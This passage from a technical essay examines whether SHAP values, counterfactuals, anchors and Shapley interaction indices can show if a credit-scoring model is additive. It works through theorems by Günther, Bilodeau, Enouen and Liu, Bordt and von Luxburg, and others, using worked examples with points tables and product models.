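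No such limit is needed if the counterfactual is provably the nearest, because everyone closer to the applicant then gets the applicant's outcome. Proving this requires a search over all features at once. A guarantee that no smaller change to a single feature would change the outcome is not enough, because it covers only people who match the applicant exactly in every other feature, and a random sample almost never includes one. Practical software doesn't guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest.

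### What the recipient must know beforehand

Apart from the last two exceptions, an explanation constrains other predictions only if the recipient already knows that the model comes from a simple class. Suppose two applicants receive the same SHAP values from the same tree of depth three, and both know that the model is a tree. Only an applicant who also knows the depth limit learns something about other people's scores. Neither can infer the limit from the explanation, because deeper trees can produce the same SHAP values.

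Günther and colleagues motivate their work with an informal conjecture that a function has useful explanations everywhere only if it is simple. Their theorems are about classes of functions, so they don't quite establish this. Even a very simple model gets uninformative SHAP values if the recipient has to allow for the possibility that it is an arbitrarily deep tree.

The theorems also don't address whether a model is additive, and an explanation that is "uninformative" in their sense can still reveal the model class. For example, an explanation could truthfully state whether the model is additive and nothing else. For someone who knows only that the model is a tree of some depth, this completely answers our question, yet it is fully uninformative by the definition above. This is because, with continuous features, no two people in a random sample have the same income, so an additive model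 with enough spikes in its income curve can produce any list of scores, as can a non-additive model.

An explanation can be informative without revealing the model's class. For example, a provably nearest counterfactual, measured by straight-line distance, does not show whether the model is additive. A linear score, which is additive, has the same nearest counterfactual if its boundary passes through that point at a right angle to the line from the applicant. A non-additive score can have exactly the same boundary.

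An additive model can also give the same anchor as a non-additive one. Its score depends on one continuous feature, and its decision changes for a band of that feature's values containing exactly the required share of exceptions. So the constructions, not the informativeness theorems, prove that a single explanation can't show whether a model is additive.

### Explanations as evidence in a hypothesis test

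Another approach treats the explanation as the data in a statistical test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user choosing between two hypotheses about a model, such as "a higher income would raise this score" and "a higher income would lower it". The user sees only the explanation $\phi$ and rejects the first hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$. The test's specificity is its worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. Guessing always gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1, such as 0.5 each for a coin flip.

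The main theorem applies to every method with two properties. Completeness is what we have called efficiency: the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average. Linearity requires that, in an additive model, each feature gets the credit it would get if its shape function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so, under mild conditions, does integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. For rich enough classes, including neural networks of moderate size, every test based on such an explanation satisfies

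$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

A SHAP value measures a feature's contribution relative to its average contribution, which depends partly on how the model scores people far from the applicant. Suppose the applicant earns £45,000 and a fifth of the population earns between £40,000 and £50,000, with incomes spread symmetrically around the applicant's. Two points tables both add 35 points for an income of £45,000. Within this band, each extra £1,000 adds one point in the first table and subtracts one in the second. Both tables subtract 8.75 points for incomes outside the band, so the average contribution is zero. Income therefore has a SHAP value of +35 in both, but a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score under the first table and lower it under the second.

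Both of these models are additive. The counterexamples in the proof of Bilodeau and colleagues are also sums of one-feature functions, so the theorem does not depend on interactions, and SHAP would fail at this task even if everyone knew that the bank used a GAM. The same reasoning applies to our question. The product $x_1x_2$ and the sum $1.5x_1+x_2$ from the previous section both have SHAP values $(3,3)$ at the same point. A test that returns "not additive" with probability $h$ given $(3,3)$ classifies the product correctly with probability $h$ and the sum correctly with probability $1-h$. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1.

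This is a worst-case result, and one confusable pair of models is enough to prove it. A test could therefore satisfy the inequality and still be right about nearly all the models that banks use. Bilodeau and colleagues examine how common failures are for their own question. They consider one-feature models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the data, the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ disagrees with the direction of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models.

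They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether explanations could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the answers by evaluating the networks on altered inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases, while plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. This is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models, but neither experiment tested whether explanations can separate additive models from others.

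Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood. The proof chooses the size of the neighbourhood separately for each model, and no single size works for all differentiable functions, so this does not contradict the result that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions.

One suggested alternative to explanations is to run the model many times. For a model with ten features and a known limit on its slope, about 20,000 evaluations can detect sensitivity with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%. This guarantee depends on knowing the slope limit in advance.

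### When SHAP passes every test

Enouen and Liu reach a more positive conclusion. They prove that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of functions if and only if the class contains no interactions (Theorem 1). Faith-SHAP, a version of SHAP that also credits groups of up to $k$ features, succeeds on every hypothesis if and only if the class contains no interactions among more than $k$ features (Theorem 2).

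Theorem 1, Enouen and Liu's positive result, is about a collection of explanations. Its proof uses what they call the SHAP trace, which contains the SHAP values at the applicant's input and at every input that differs from it in one feature. The theorem is therefore consistent with the two points tables above, which have no interactions but can't be told apart by the SHAP values at the applicant's input alone. With the trace, the applicant could see how the contribution of income changes as income rises, and would immediately know which table the bank uses. Enouen and Liu argue that a SHAP value is a height, not a slope, so one shouldn't expect a single value to show what a small change would do.

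The negative half depends on how much of the trace is used. Take the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, with independent zero-mean features. As $x_1$ varies, its SHAP value is $1.5x_1$, and as $x_2$ varies, its SHAP value is $x_2$. Adding the two curves gives the earlier additive model, $1.5x_1+x_2$, which has the same two curves. Enouen and Liu reconstruct a function from the trace in this way, so their reconstruction confuses the two models. But the trace as they define it also contains the SHAP value of $x_1$ as $x_2$ varies. That value changes for the product and stays constant for the sum, so the whole trace can be used to distinguish them.

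The "only if" part also fails for some classes. For example, a class that contains only $x_1x_2$ and the constant zero has an interaction, but a single list is enough to tell the two functions apart at most inputs. The proof assumes that the class also contains all interaction-free functions.

"No interactions" here means no interactions in the observational decomposition, a stricter condition than additivity when features are correlated. In the earlier example where permanent jobs and freedom from debt always go together, the model was a points table but had an observational interaction of −40. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't guarantee success for all additive models.

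### Are the classes realistic?

One objection is that nobody trains a tree of unlimited depth or a network with a spike at every customer's income. Banks use software whose default settings limit the model's complexity. If the recipient knows those limits, the positive results apply.

The theorems require only a positive probability that an explanation rules something out, and this probability can be too small to matter. For example, a boosted model with 300 trees of depth six is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 1,800, which could have up to $2^{1800}$ leaves. Someone who knows only this limit learns something from SHAP values in the technical sense, but the proof relies on a sample that uses every available leaf. The theorems don't measure how much information an explanation carries, and Günther and colleagues name measuring it as the natural next step.

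Negative results don't always require complicated functions. Gradients are uninformative even for the wiggly linear functions, which can be as close to a straight line as one likes. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues uses rich classes of functions, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions with one number per feature fail even on extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed.

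Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful to someone debugging a model or exploring data, who can treat an explanation as a hint and check it. They are concerned with high-stakes decisions, where a refused applicant or a doctor wants to draw reliable conclusions about what the model would do in other cases and often can't run it to find out. I think this reply is right about what an explanation can guarantee. Realistic models may well be simple enough for explanations to be useful, but the applicant has to learn that from the bank or another source, because the explanation is also consistent with models that aren't simple enough.

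## What a collection of explanations can prove

An applicant who cannot tell from one list whether the bank's model is additive could ask other customers for theirs. If the model is additive, two customers with the same income have the same interventional SHAP value for income, so a difference proves that the model has an interaction. But the test can give the wrong answer if the bank computes another kind of SHAP value or explains another output of the model, and it is inconclusive if no two customers have exactly the same income.

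### Recovery and its converse

For an additive model, the interventional value function is

$$v(S)=f_0+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j\notin S}\mathrm{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

Revealing feature $j$ replaces the average of its shape function with the function's value for this applicant. That change is the same whichever features came earlier, so averaging over orders leaves it as it is:

$$\phi_j(x)=f_j(x_j)-\mathrm{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

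This is the order-1 case of the recovery theorem by Bordt and von Luxburg, which the additive twin relied on. Every average in the formula involves only one feature, so correlations between features have no effect. In a dependence plot, which shows many customers' SHAP values for income against their incomes, all the dots lie on the model's income curve, shifted up or down to average zero.

*SHAP Values of Additive Models*, on Michael's and Christian's Blog, demonstrates this with three features whose pairwise correlations are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.58. It fits two additive models to them, a regression with polynomial terms and a boosted model of 300 single-split trees, and the SHAP values reproduce each model's additive components. These values describe the fitted model rather than the process that generated the data. In the R version, the formula that generated the data adds 1 when a yes/no feature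 is true, but the fitted regression adds only 0.683, and the SHAP values for "true" and "false" also differ by 0.683.

The converse follows from efficiency. Rearranged, the efficiency property is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{E}[f(X)]+\sum_{j=1}^d\phi_j(x).$$

If each $\phi_j(x)$ depends on $x_j$ alone, the model is a constant plus a sum of one-feature functions, which is the definition of an additive model. A model is therefore additive if and only if, at all inputs, each feature's interventional SHAP value depends on that feature alone.

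"All inputs" includes combinations that no real customer has. Suppose again that having a permanent job and having no debts always go together, and that half the population has both. One model adds 40 points for each, and another adds 80 points only for people who have both. Under either model, each feature has a SHAP value of +20 for people with both advantages and −20 for people with neither. The two models therefore produce the same lists for the entire population, even though the first would give 40 points to a person with a permanent job and debts, and the second would give none.

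### Same value, different credit

The product $x_1x_2$ and the sum $1.5x_1+x_2$ have the same SHAP values, $(3,3)$, at the point $(2,3)$. A second explanation at $(2,-3)$ distinguishes them. The product's first SHAP value is $x_1x_2/2$, so it falls from 3 to −3 although $x_1$ is still 2. The sum's is $1.5x_1$, which stays at 3. No additive model can give the first feature SHAP values of 3 and −3 at these two points, so the product's two explanations together show that it is not additive.

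With two features, the size of such a change is exactly half the change in the interaction:

$$\phi_1(x_1,x_2)-\phi_1(x_1,x_2')=\tfrac12\bigl(f_{12}(x_1,x_2)-f_{12}(x_1,x_2')\bigr).$$

With more features, the change is the sum of shares of all the interactions that involve the first feature, and these shares can cancel. In the model $x_1x_2+x_1x_3$, with independent zero-mean features, the first SHAP value is zero at both $(2,3,-3)$ and $(2,-3,3)$. So equal values for two customers don't show whether a model is additive, although unequal values are enough to refute additivity.

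A reader can run this test by eye on a dependence plot. If a model is additive, all dots at the same feature value have the same height, so dots at different heights above one value indicate an interaction. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls this vertical dispersion. In the paper's model of mortality risk, the SHAP value for a blood pressure of 180 mmHg varies from person to person because the model treats high blood pressure as more serious when it begins early in life. Plots from trained models whose class is already known test the method more directly.

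### Vertical spread without an interaction

Observational SHAP values can spread even when the model is as simple as $x_1+x_2$. Let both features be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Knowing $x_1$ then also changes the expected value of $x_2$, to $\rho x_1$. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the first SHAP value is

$$\phi_1=\Bigl(1+\frac{\rho}{2}\Bigr)x_1-\frac{\rho}{2}x_2.$$

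Suppose a model predicts $x_1+x_2$, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The conditional SHAP value of $x_1$ is then $1.25x_1-0.25x_2$. For two people with $x_1=1$, this value is 0.75 if $x_2=2$ and 1.5 if $x_2=-1$. The difference is not evidence of an interaction, because the model is additive and the features are correlated. Interventional SHAP gives both people a value of 1.

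In this example, the observational SHAP dots scatter around a line of slope 1.125, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 at each value of $x_1$. An analyst could easily mistake that spread for a modest interaction. Spread in observational SHAP values therefore no longer shows that a model is non-additive, although a complete absence of spread at all inputs would still show that it is additive, by the efficiency property.

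Lundberg and colleagues' program, TreeExplainer, estimates conditional averages by default from the way training examples pass through each tree, but it has an option to treat the features as independent. Under the default, a tree that splits first on job status and then on debts can produce spread if the two are correlated, even if the tree's function is additive. Some of the spread in a default plot may therefore come from correlation. A sum of single-split trees avoids this problem because each tree uses only one feature.

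The second false alarm comes from the choice of output. Suppose a logistic GAM gives log-odds of approval of 0 to applicants who have debt and no permanent job, and adds 2 for having a permanent job and 2 for being free of debt.

| Applicant | Log-odds | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| neither advantage | 0 | 0.500 |
| permanent job only | 2 | 0.881 |
| no debts only | 2 | 0.881 |
| both | 4 | 0.982 |

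If an output is additive, the value with both advantages, minus the two values with only one advantage, plus the value with neither, must be zero. This second difference is $4-2-2+0=0$ for the log-odds, but $0.982-0.881-0.881+0.500=-0.28$ for the probabilities. The second advantage adds less probability than the first because the first has already made approval likely.

If half the population has each advantage and the two are independent, a permanent job has a SHAP value of 8.6 percentage points for applicants without debts and 15.5 for applicants with debts. Its SHAP value on the log-odds scale is 1 for both groups. The spread on the probability scale is real, because the probability is not an additive function of the features. It is misleading only if the question is whether the bank uses a readable GAM. A recipient can convert the four probabilities back to log-odds and see that the second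 difference becomes zero, but can't convert SHAP values this way, because SHAP averages the probabilities first.

A bank could also create spread by changing its background data, the sample over which SHAP averages, between customers. According to Michael's and Christian's Blog, different background data change the estimated baseline and hence the SHAP values. In an additive model, new background data move the whole income curve up or down. Suppose the average contribution of income is 3 points higher among this month's applicants than among last month's. If two people have the same income but each is compared with a different month's applicants, their SHAP values for income will differ by 3 points. Lists are only comparable if the bank used the same background data for all of them.

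### Why many random explanations can still be uninformative

Günther and colleagues extend their framework from one explanation to any finite number of explanations at randomly chosen inputs. Their Theorem 10.1 states that methods that are fully uninformative with one explanation remain so with many. Even a million gradients don't rule out any scores for a sample of other people if the model can be any differentiable function, and a million SHAP lists don't either if the model can be a tree of any depth. The same is true of ordinary counterfactuals, and of anchors with exceptions if the anchors don't overlap.

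The theorem needs that last condition because two overlapping anchors can together show that some predictions are certain. Suppose one rule covers 100,000 people, of whom 3% are exceptions to the prediction "bad loan". A narrower rule covers 50,000 of the same people, and 6% of them are exceptions. Both rules have 3,000 exceptions, so all the exceptions to the wider rule are also covered by the narrower one, and the model must predict "bad loan" for everyone covered only by the wider rule.

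The theorem is compatible with recovery from SHAP lists because a finite number of lists leaves gaps in each curve. The theorem covers GAMs whose shape functions are trees of any depth, and for these models every SHAP list gives one exact point on each centred shape function. A thousand lists therefore give the height of the income curve at only a thousand incomes. If income is continuous, a new random customer almost certainly has a different income, and the curve can have a spike of any height there, as it could after one explanation. Recovering the whole curve requires explanations at all incomes, or a limit on how much the curve can change between the known ones.

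The proof for one explanation also works for any finite collection of explanations if the trees may have interactions. Inputs that share an exact value with at least one explained customer still have a total probability of zero, so the model can give everyone else in a sample any scores.

An additive twin can also match many explanations at once. Suppose the features are continuous and no two of the explained customers share a value on any feature. The twin is the population's average score plus one shape function per feature. Each shape function equals customer $k$'s SHAP value for that feature in a tiny interval around customer $k$'s feature value, and elsewhere it is a constant chosen to make the function average to zero. This model gives each of these customers the correct list of SHAP values and, by efficiency, the correct score.

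A thousand random explanations of $x_1x_2$ do not strictly rule out an additive model, because its curves could pass through every dot in both dependence plots if they jumped up and down often enough. A reader who sees an interaction in a plot is comparing nearby dots, such as one at 2.000 and another at 2.001, and assuming that a shape function would not fall from 3 to −3 between them. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it comes from the reader's knowledge of models, not from the SHAP values.

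A recipient who knows a limit on the slope can prove that a model has an interaction. Suppose the recipient knows that, if the model is additive, its income curve changes by at most 2 points per £1,000. In an additive model, the SHAP values for income of two customers who earn £45,000 and £45,200 would then differ by at most 0.4 points. If those values are +35 and +20, the model has an interaction.

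Without such a limit, a refutation requires two inputs that share a value exactly. Ages in whole years and yes/no answers often match exactly, so real loan data may allow a strict test even though random continuous data do not. Someone who can choose which inputs to explain can create such pairs, as at $(2,3)$ and $(2,-3)$. Enouen and Liu's SHAP trace does this systematically by changing one feature at a time.

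Confirming additivity is harder, even when the inputs can be chosen. For any additive model with continuous features and any finite set of explained inputs, there are two small boxes in the input space that contain equal shares of the population and no input that shares a feature value with an explained one. Adding 50 points to the model's score in the first box and subtracting 50 in the second creates an interaction, but the average score and all the scores and SHAP values in the collection stay the same. More explanations shrink the regions where an interaction could go undetected but don't eliminate them.

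There are exceptions when the set of possible models or inputs is limited enough. A table with ten yes/no features has only 1,024 possible rows, and explanations of all of them settle the question. Knowledge of the model's form can be more powerful still. Suppose the recipient knows that the model is

$$f(x)=a+bx_1+cx_2+e\,x_1x_2,$$

with independent zero-mean features. Then $\phi_1=x_1(b+ex_2/2)$. Dividing the first SHAP value by $x_1$ gives the same result for two random inputs only if $e=0$, so two lists are enough to confirm or refute additivity. A slope limit alone is weaker than this. With enough explained inputs, it could show that the model is within a few points of an additive one, but very small interactions would remain possible.

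A large collection of explanations could make an additive model with thousands of sharp jumps very improbable, but Theorem 10.1 covers only what the collection rules out with certainty. So a finite collection can refute additivity but can't confirm it unless the recipient makes assumptions about the model or can check every possible input.

### What averages discard

Researchers often reduce a whole collection to one number per feature, the average absolute SHAP value:

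$$\overline{\phi}_j=\mathrm{E}\bigl[\,|\phi_j(X)|\,\bigr].$$

Some analysts plot each feature's average absolute SHAP value as a bar chart and treat the features with short bars as unimportant. This chart can't show whether a model is additive, because the average discards the sign of each SHAP value and the input at which it occurred. A reader needs both to compare inputs that share a feature value. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent with standard normal distributions. Both features of the product $x_1x_2$ have an average absolute SHAP value of about 0.32. The additive model $0.4x_1+0.4x_2$ has almost exactly the same bars.

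Lundberg and colleagues point out that these bar charts also combine the size of an effect with how common it is. A feature with SHAP values of +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half has an average magnitude of 1. So does a feature with a SHAP value of 50 for 1% of people and about −0.5 for everyone else. For the people in that 1%, the second feature may be the most important one.

The choice of output can even reverse the order of the bars. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, in SHAP's documentation, uses a function that adds 1 to the log-odds when feature A is above 0 and 100 when feature B is above 1.5. Both features are normally distributed, so B is above 1.5 in only about 7% of cases. On the log-odds scale, B's average absolute SHAP value is about 25 times A's. On the probability scale, it is less than half of A's, because a probability cannot rise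 above 1 however many log-odds B adds.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that one can't always drop a feature whose average SHAP value is near zero, or even exactly zero. In their counterexample, all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The predictions on the ring clearly depend on the first feature, but its interventional SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring.

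A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose only four inputs occur, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, each with probability one quarter, and the model is

$$f(x)=x_1(1-4x_2^2).$$

At all four inputs the prediction equals $x_1$. But $v(\{1\})$ also includes combinations that never occur, such as $(1,1)$, where the model's output is −3. The average over all values of $x_2$ is $v(\{1\})=-x_1$, while $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\emptyset)$ are zero. The first SHAP value is therefore

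$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(-x_1+f(x)\bigr),$$

which is zero at every input that occurs. The second feature receives all the credit, although the predictions for real inputs don't depend on it. Its SHAP value is 1 at $(1,0)$ and −1 at $(-1,0)$, so its dependence plot has vertical spread at $x_2=0$. The spread correctly shows that the function is not additive, but the interaction affects only inputs that never occur.

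To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose including those missing combinations. They define an extended distribution, in which each feature has its usual distribution but all features are independent. The extended support is every combination that this distribution allows. They show in Theorem 6 that a model ignores feature $i$ on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on that support. In the small example, $\phi_1$ is −2 at $(1,1)$, so the first feature would no longer appear irrelevant.

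In their proof, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write a SHAP value as the difference between two averages of $v(S)$, one over groups that contain feature $i$ and one over groups that do not. The second average never depends on $x_i$. If the SHAP value is always zero, the two averages are equal, so the first can't depend on $x_i$ either. The hard step is to show that $f$ itself then doesn't depend on $x_i$. When features are dependent, the result of averaging over one group of features and then another can change with the order. They handle this with Lie algebra, a branch of mathematics for operations whose order matters.

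Theorem 11 covers averages that are small but not zero. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, suppose the average absolute SHAP value of feature $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$ when both the SHAP values and their average use the extended distribution. Then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

$$\mathrm{E}^*\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{E}^*$ is the average over the extended distribution. The factor $d^2$ makes this a weak guarantee for large tables. A constant function always achieves a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from a model with outputs in this range, so the theorem says nothing useful unless $\varepsilon$ is below $0.25/d^2$. That threshold is 0.0025 for 10 features and 0.000025 for 100.

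The change is easy to make. An analyst shuffles each column separately, runs KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and averages the absolute values. Theorem 12 gives a similar guarantee for this procedure, with an added term for sampling error. The guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP is not close to the true SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the procedure as a correction for people who already use SHAP to select features. They don't recommend it as the best way to select them, since better methods exist.

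The argument behind Theorem 6 also strengthens the converse from efficiency, which required every feature's SHAP value to depend on that feature alone. Suppose we know only that income's SHAP value depends on income alone throughout the extended support, and call that value $h(x_i)$. Subtracting $h(x_i)$ from the model leaves a function for which income's SHAP value is constant, and the same proof shows that this function ignores income. The original model is therefore $h(x_i)$ plus a function of the other features, so income does not interact with any other feature. A dependence plot for income alone would establish this, but only if it covered every combination of feature values in the extended support.

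## What interaction terms add to an explanation

Showing that the product $x_1x_2$ is not additive takes two well-chosen SHAP lists, but one explanation is enough if it assigns credit to pairs of features as well as single ones. At $(2,3)$, with independent zero-mean features, such an explanation gives the product main effects of 0 and 0 and an interaction of 6. It gives the additive model $1.5x_1+x_2$, which has the same SHAP values at that point, main effects of 3 and 3 and an interaction of 0.

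### The Shapley interaction index

Suppose we already know the features in a group $T$ and then learn two more, $i$ and $j$. The part of the change that neither feature produces alone is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

If $T$ is empty, this is the pair term $f_{ij}$ of the functional decomposition. It can change as $T$ grows, because a larger interaction takes effect only once we know all its members. The same alternating sum works for a group $S$ of any size:

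$$\Delta_S(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

The Shapley interaction index, which the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages this quantity over all groups $T$ of other features:

$$I_S=\sum_{T\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|S|-|T|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S(T).$$

The weights come from a random order, as they do for the Shapley value. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes fusing the features in $S$ into one player, shuffling that player with the other features, and letting $T$ be the features that come before it. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that drawing a probability $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then revealing each feature outside $S$ with probability $p$, gives the same average.

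This second procedure makes it easy to see what happens to larger interactions. An interaction between $S$ and $k$ other features counts only if all $k$ are revealed, which has probability $p^k$, and the average of $p^k$ over all $p$ is $1/(k+1)$. So

$$I_S=f_S+\tfrac12\sum_{j}f_{S\cup\{j\}}+\tfrac13\sum_{j<k}f_{S\cup\{j,k\}}+\dots$$

For a single feature, this is the equal-share formula for SHAP values. For a pair, it is the pair term plus half of every three-way interaction that includes the pair, a third of every four-way one, and so on.

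### Keeping the total right

We can't simply append these indices to a SHAP list, because the SHAP values already add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average. For the product at $(2,3)$, the list $(3,3)$ plus an interaction of 6 would make 12. The $n$-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg correct for this one order at a time. They start from the SHAP values, $\Phi^1_i=\phi_i$, and continue with

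$$\Phi^n_S=\begin{cases}I_S & \text{if } |S|=n,\\[4pt] \Phi^{n-1}_S+B_{n-|S|}\displaystyle\sum_{K}I_{S\cup K} & \text{if } |S|<n,\end{cases}$$

where $K$ runs over all groups of $n-|S|$ features outside $S$. The constants are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin $B_0=1$, $B_1=-\tfrac12$, $B_2=\tfrac16$, $B_3=0$ and $B_4=-\tfrac1{30}$.

The weights follow from the requirement that the total stay the same. Going from order 1 to order 2 adds $I_{ij}$ for each pair, so the value of each feature in the pair must fall by half of $I_{ij}$, which gives $B_1=-\tfrac12$. Going from order 2 to order 3 adds $I_{ijk}$ for each triple. The values of the triple's three pairs each fall by half of $I_{ijk}$, and the values of its three single features each change by $B_2$ times $I_{ijk}$. The total is unchanged if $1-\tfrac32+3B_2=0$, so $B_2=\tfrac16$. Every further order adds one equation with one new unknown,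 so the Bernoulli numbers are the only weights that keep the total unchanged, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) note in *KernelSHAP-IQ*.

At order 2, the pair terms are the interaction indices, and the main effects are

$$\Phi^2_i=\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{j}I_{ij}.$$

For the product, this gives each feature a main effect of $3-\tfrac12\cdot 6=0$. The additive twin has no interaction to subtract, so both of its main effects stay at 3.

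The corrections cancel in the total whatever the interaction indices are, so a correct total is no evidence that the indices are right. If a program wrongly computed an interaction of 10 for the product, the main effects would come out at −2 each and the total would still be 6. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) uses this cancellation to keep its estimates consistent.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* gives an example from a model of Californian house prices. For a property in San Francisco, ordinary SHAP credits both longitude and latitude with raising the predicted price. The pairwise explanation moves latitude's positive credit to the combination of the two coordinates, which identifies the city.

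If $n$ equals the number of features, the $n$-Shapley values are exactly the terms $f_S$ of the functional decomposition at that input. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this by counting how often each $v(M)$ occurs in the formula for a group $S$. The Bernoulli numbers cancel every occurrence except those in which $M$ lies inside $S$. The explanation then loses no information about the game, because adding up the terms inside any group $S$ recovers $v(S)$. Low-order explanations lose most of this information. With ten features, a pairwise explanation has 55 numbers and a three-way explanation has 175, compared with 1,023 for the whole game.

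When an explanation includes interactions of every order, each term depends only on its own features. Two applicants with the same income therefore have the same main effect for income, even if the model has interactions, and a dependence plot of these main effects has no vertical spread. Hiabu and colleagues conclude that a local explanation that covers all interactions is a global one. Their conclusion applies to the terms as functions of the input, but one applicant's explanation gives the value of each function at only one point.

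### What one explanation can now refute

The recovery result for additive models extends to higher orders. Bordt and von Luxburg prove (Theorem 8) that if a model is a GAM of order $n$, its interventional $n$-Shapley values are the terms of its decomposition, and all larger terms are zero. The larger terms are zero because each term $g_T$ of the model involves at most $n$ features, so any group $S$ of more than $n$ features includes at least one that is not in $T$. Fixing that feature's value doesn't change the average of $g_T$, so in the alternating sum for $S$, each value with that feature cancels the matching value without it. The interventional result holds even if features are correlated, but the observational version requires independent features.

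In an additive model, every interventional pair term is zero, so a single non-zero pair term shows that the model isn't additive. The applicant doesn't need to know anything about the model beforehand, such as a slope limit or tree depth. But the pair term must be exact and refer to the right output, such as log-odds rather than probability.

A pair term can even distinguish two models that give the same scores to everyone in a population. In the earlier example of two models with identical SHAP lists, half the people have both a permanent job and no debts, and half have neither advantage. One model adds 40 points for each advantage, and the other adds 80 only for both together. For someone with both, the pairwise explanation gives the first model main effects of 20 and 20 and no interaction, and the second model main effects of 0 and 0 and an interaction of 40. The explanations differ because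 interventional averages include combinations that no one in the population has, such as a permanent job with debts.

Showing that a model is not additive is still far from recovering it. If $x_1$ has variance 1, the function $\tfrac23(x_1^2-1)x_2$ has the same explanation at $(2,3)$ as the product $x_1x_2$, with both main effects equal to 0 and an interaction of 6. But at $(1,3)$, the product is 3 and this function is 0.

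The explanation may also reveal nothing about other people's scores. Günther and colleagues' construction for SHAP and deep trees leaves every $v(S)$ unchanged, not just the SHAP values, so the full decomposition stays the same. An applicant who allows for trees of any depth can therefore learn from one explanation that the model has an interaction but still be unable to rule out any scores for a random sample of other applicants.

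### Zero terms

At $(0,5)$, the product model $x_1x_2$ predicts 0, and $v$ is 0 for every group of features, so the main effects and the interaction are all zero. A model that always predicts 0 is additive and has the same explanation, so a zero interaction here doesn't confirm that the model is additive.

If the features are continuous, the same problem arises at every input, not only at points like $(0,5)$, whose first feature is exactly average. Adding 50 points in one small box and subtracting 50 in another, as before, gives an additive model an interaction without changing any $v(S)$ for the applicant being explained, so even the explanation with terms of every order contains only main effects.

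Knowing the model's form can make the inference possible here too. If the applicant knows that the model is $a+bx_1+cx_2+e\,x_1x_2$, with independent zero-mean features, the interaction term in the explanation is $e\,x_1x_2$. One pairwise explanation at a point where neither feature is zero then determines $e$, and the model is additive if and only if $e=0$. With ordinary SHAP values, the applicant needed two lists.

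Zero pair terms are even weaker evidence when the explanation stops at pairs, because a pair term and a share of a larger interaction can cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority rule as an example. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least two of three advantages, and the value function treats unknown advantages as absent. For an applicant with all three, each pair has a term of 1, since any two advantages are enough for approval, and the three-way term is −2, which brings the total down to 1. The interaction index of each pair is $1+\tfrac12(-2)=0$. The 2-Shapley values are therefore one third for each advantage and zero for each pair, as they would be if the lender's model were a points table.

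### A three-way interaction seen through pairs

For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,2,3)$, again with independent zero-mean features, the prediction is 6. If even one feature is unknown, $v$ is 0, so the only non-zero term in the decomposition is a three-way interaction of 6.

A pairwise explanation has no place for it. Each feature has a SHAP value of $6/3=2$, and each pair has an interaction index of $6/2=3$. The main effect of each feature at order 2 is

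$$\Phi^2_i=2-\tfrac12(3+3)=-1.$$

The explanation therefore consists of three main effects of −1 and three pair terms of 3, which add up to 6. It correctly refutes additivity, but the model has no main effects or pair terms of its own. The second-order model

$$g(x)=-x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac13x_3+\tfrac32x_1x_2+x_1x_3+\tfrac12x_2x_3$$

does have them, with exactly these values at $(1,2,3)$. The pairwise explanation can't distinguish the two models.

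At order 3, the explanations of the product and $g$ differ. The product's pair terms become $3-\tfrac12\cdot6=0$, its main effects become $-1+\tfrac16\cdot6=0$, and its three-way term is 6. For $g$, the main effects stay at −1, the pair terms stay at 3, and the three-way term is 0.

The recursion is the better way to check such numbers, because the general coefficient formula printed in Theorem 6 of the paper has a wrong binomial coefficient. That formula gives main effects of 0.5 here, so the terms would add up to 10.5.

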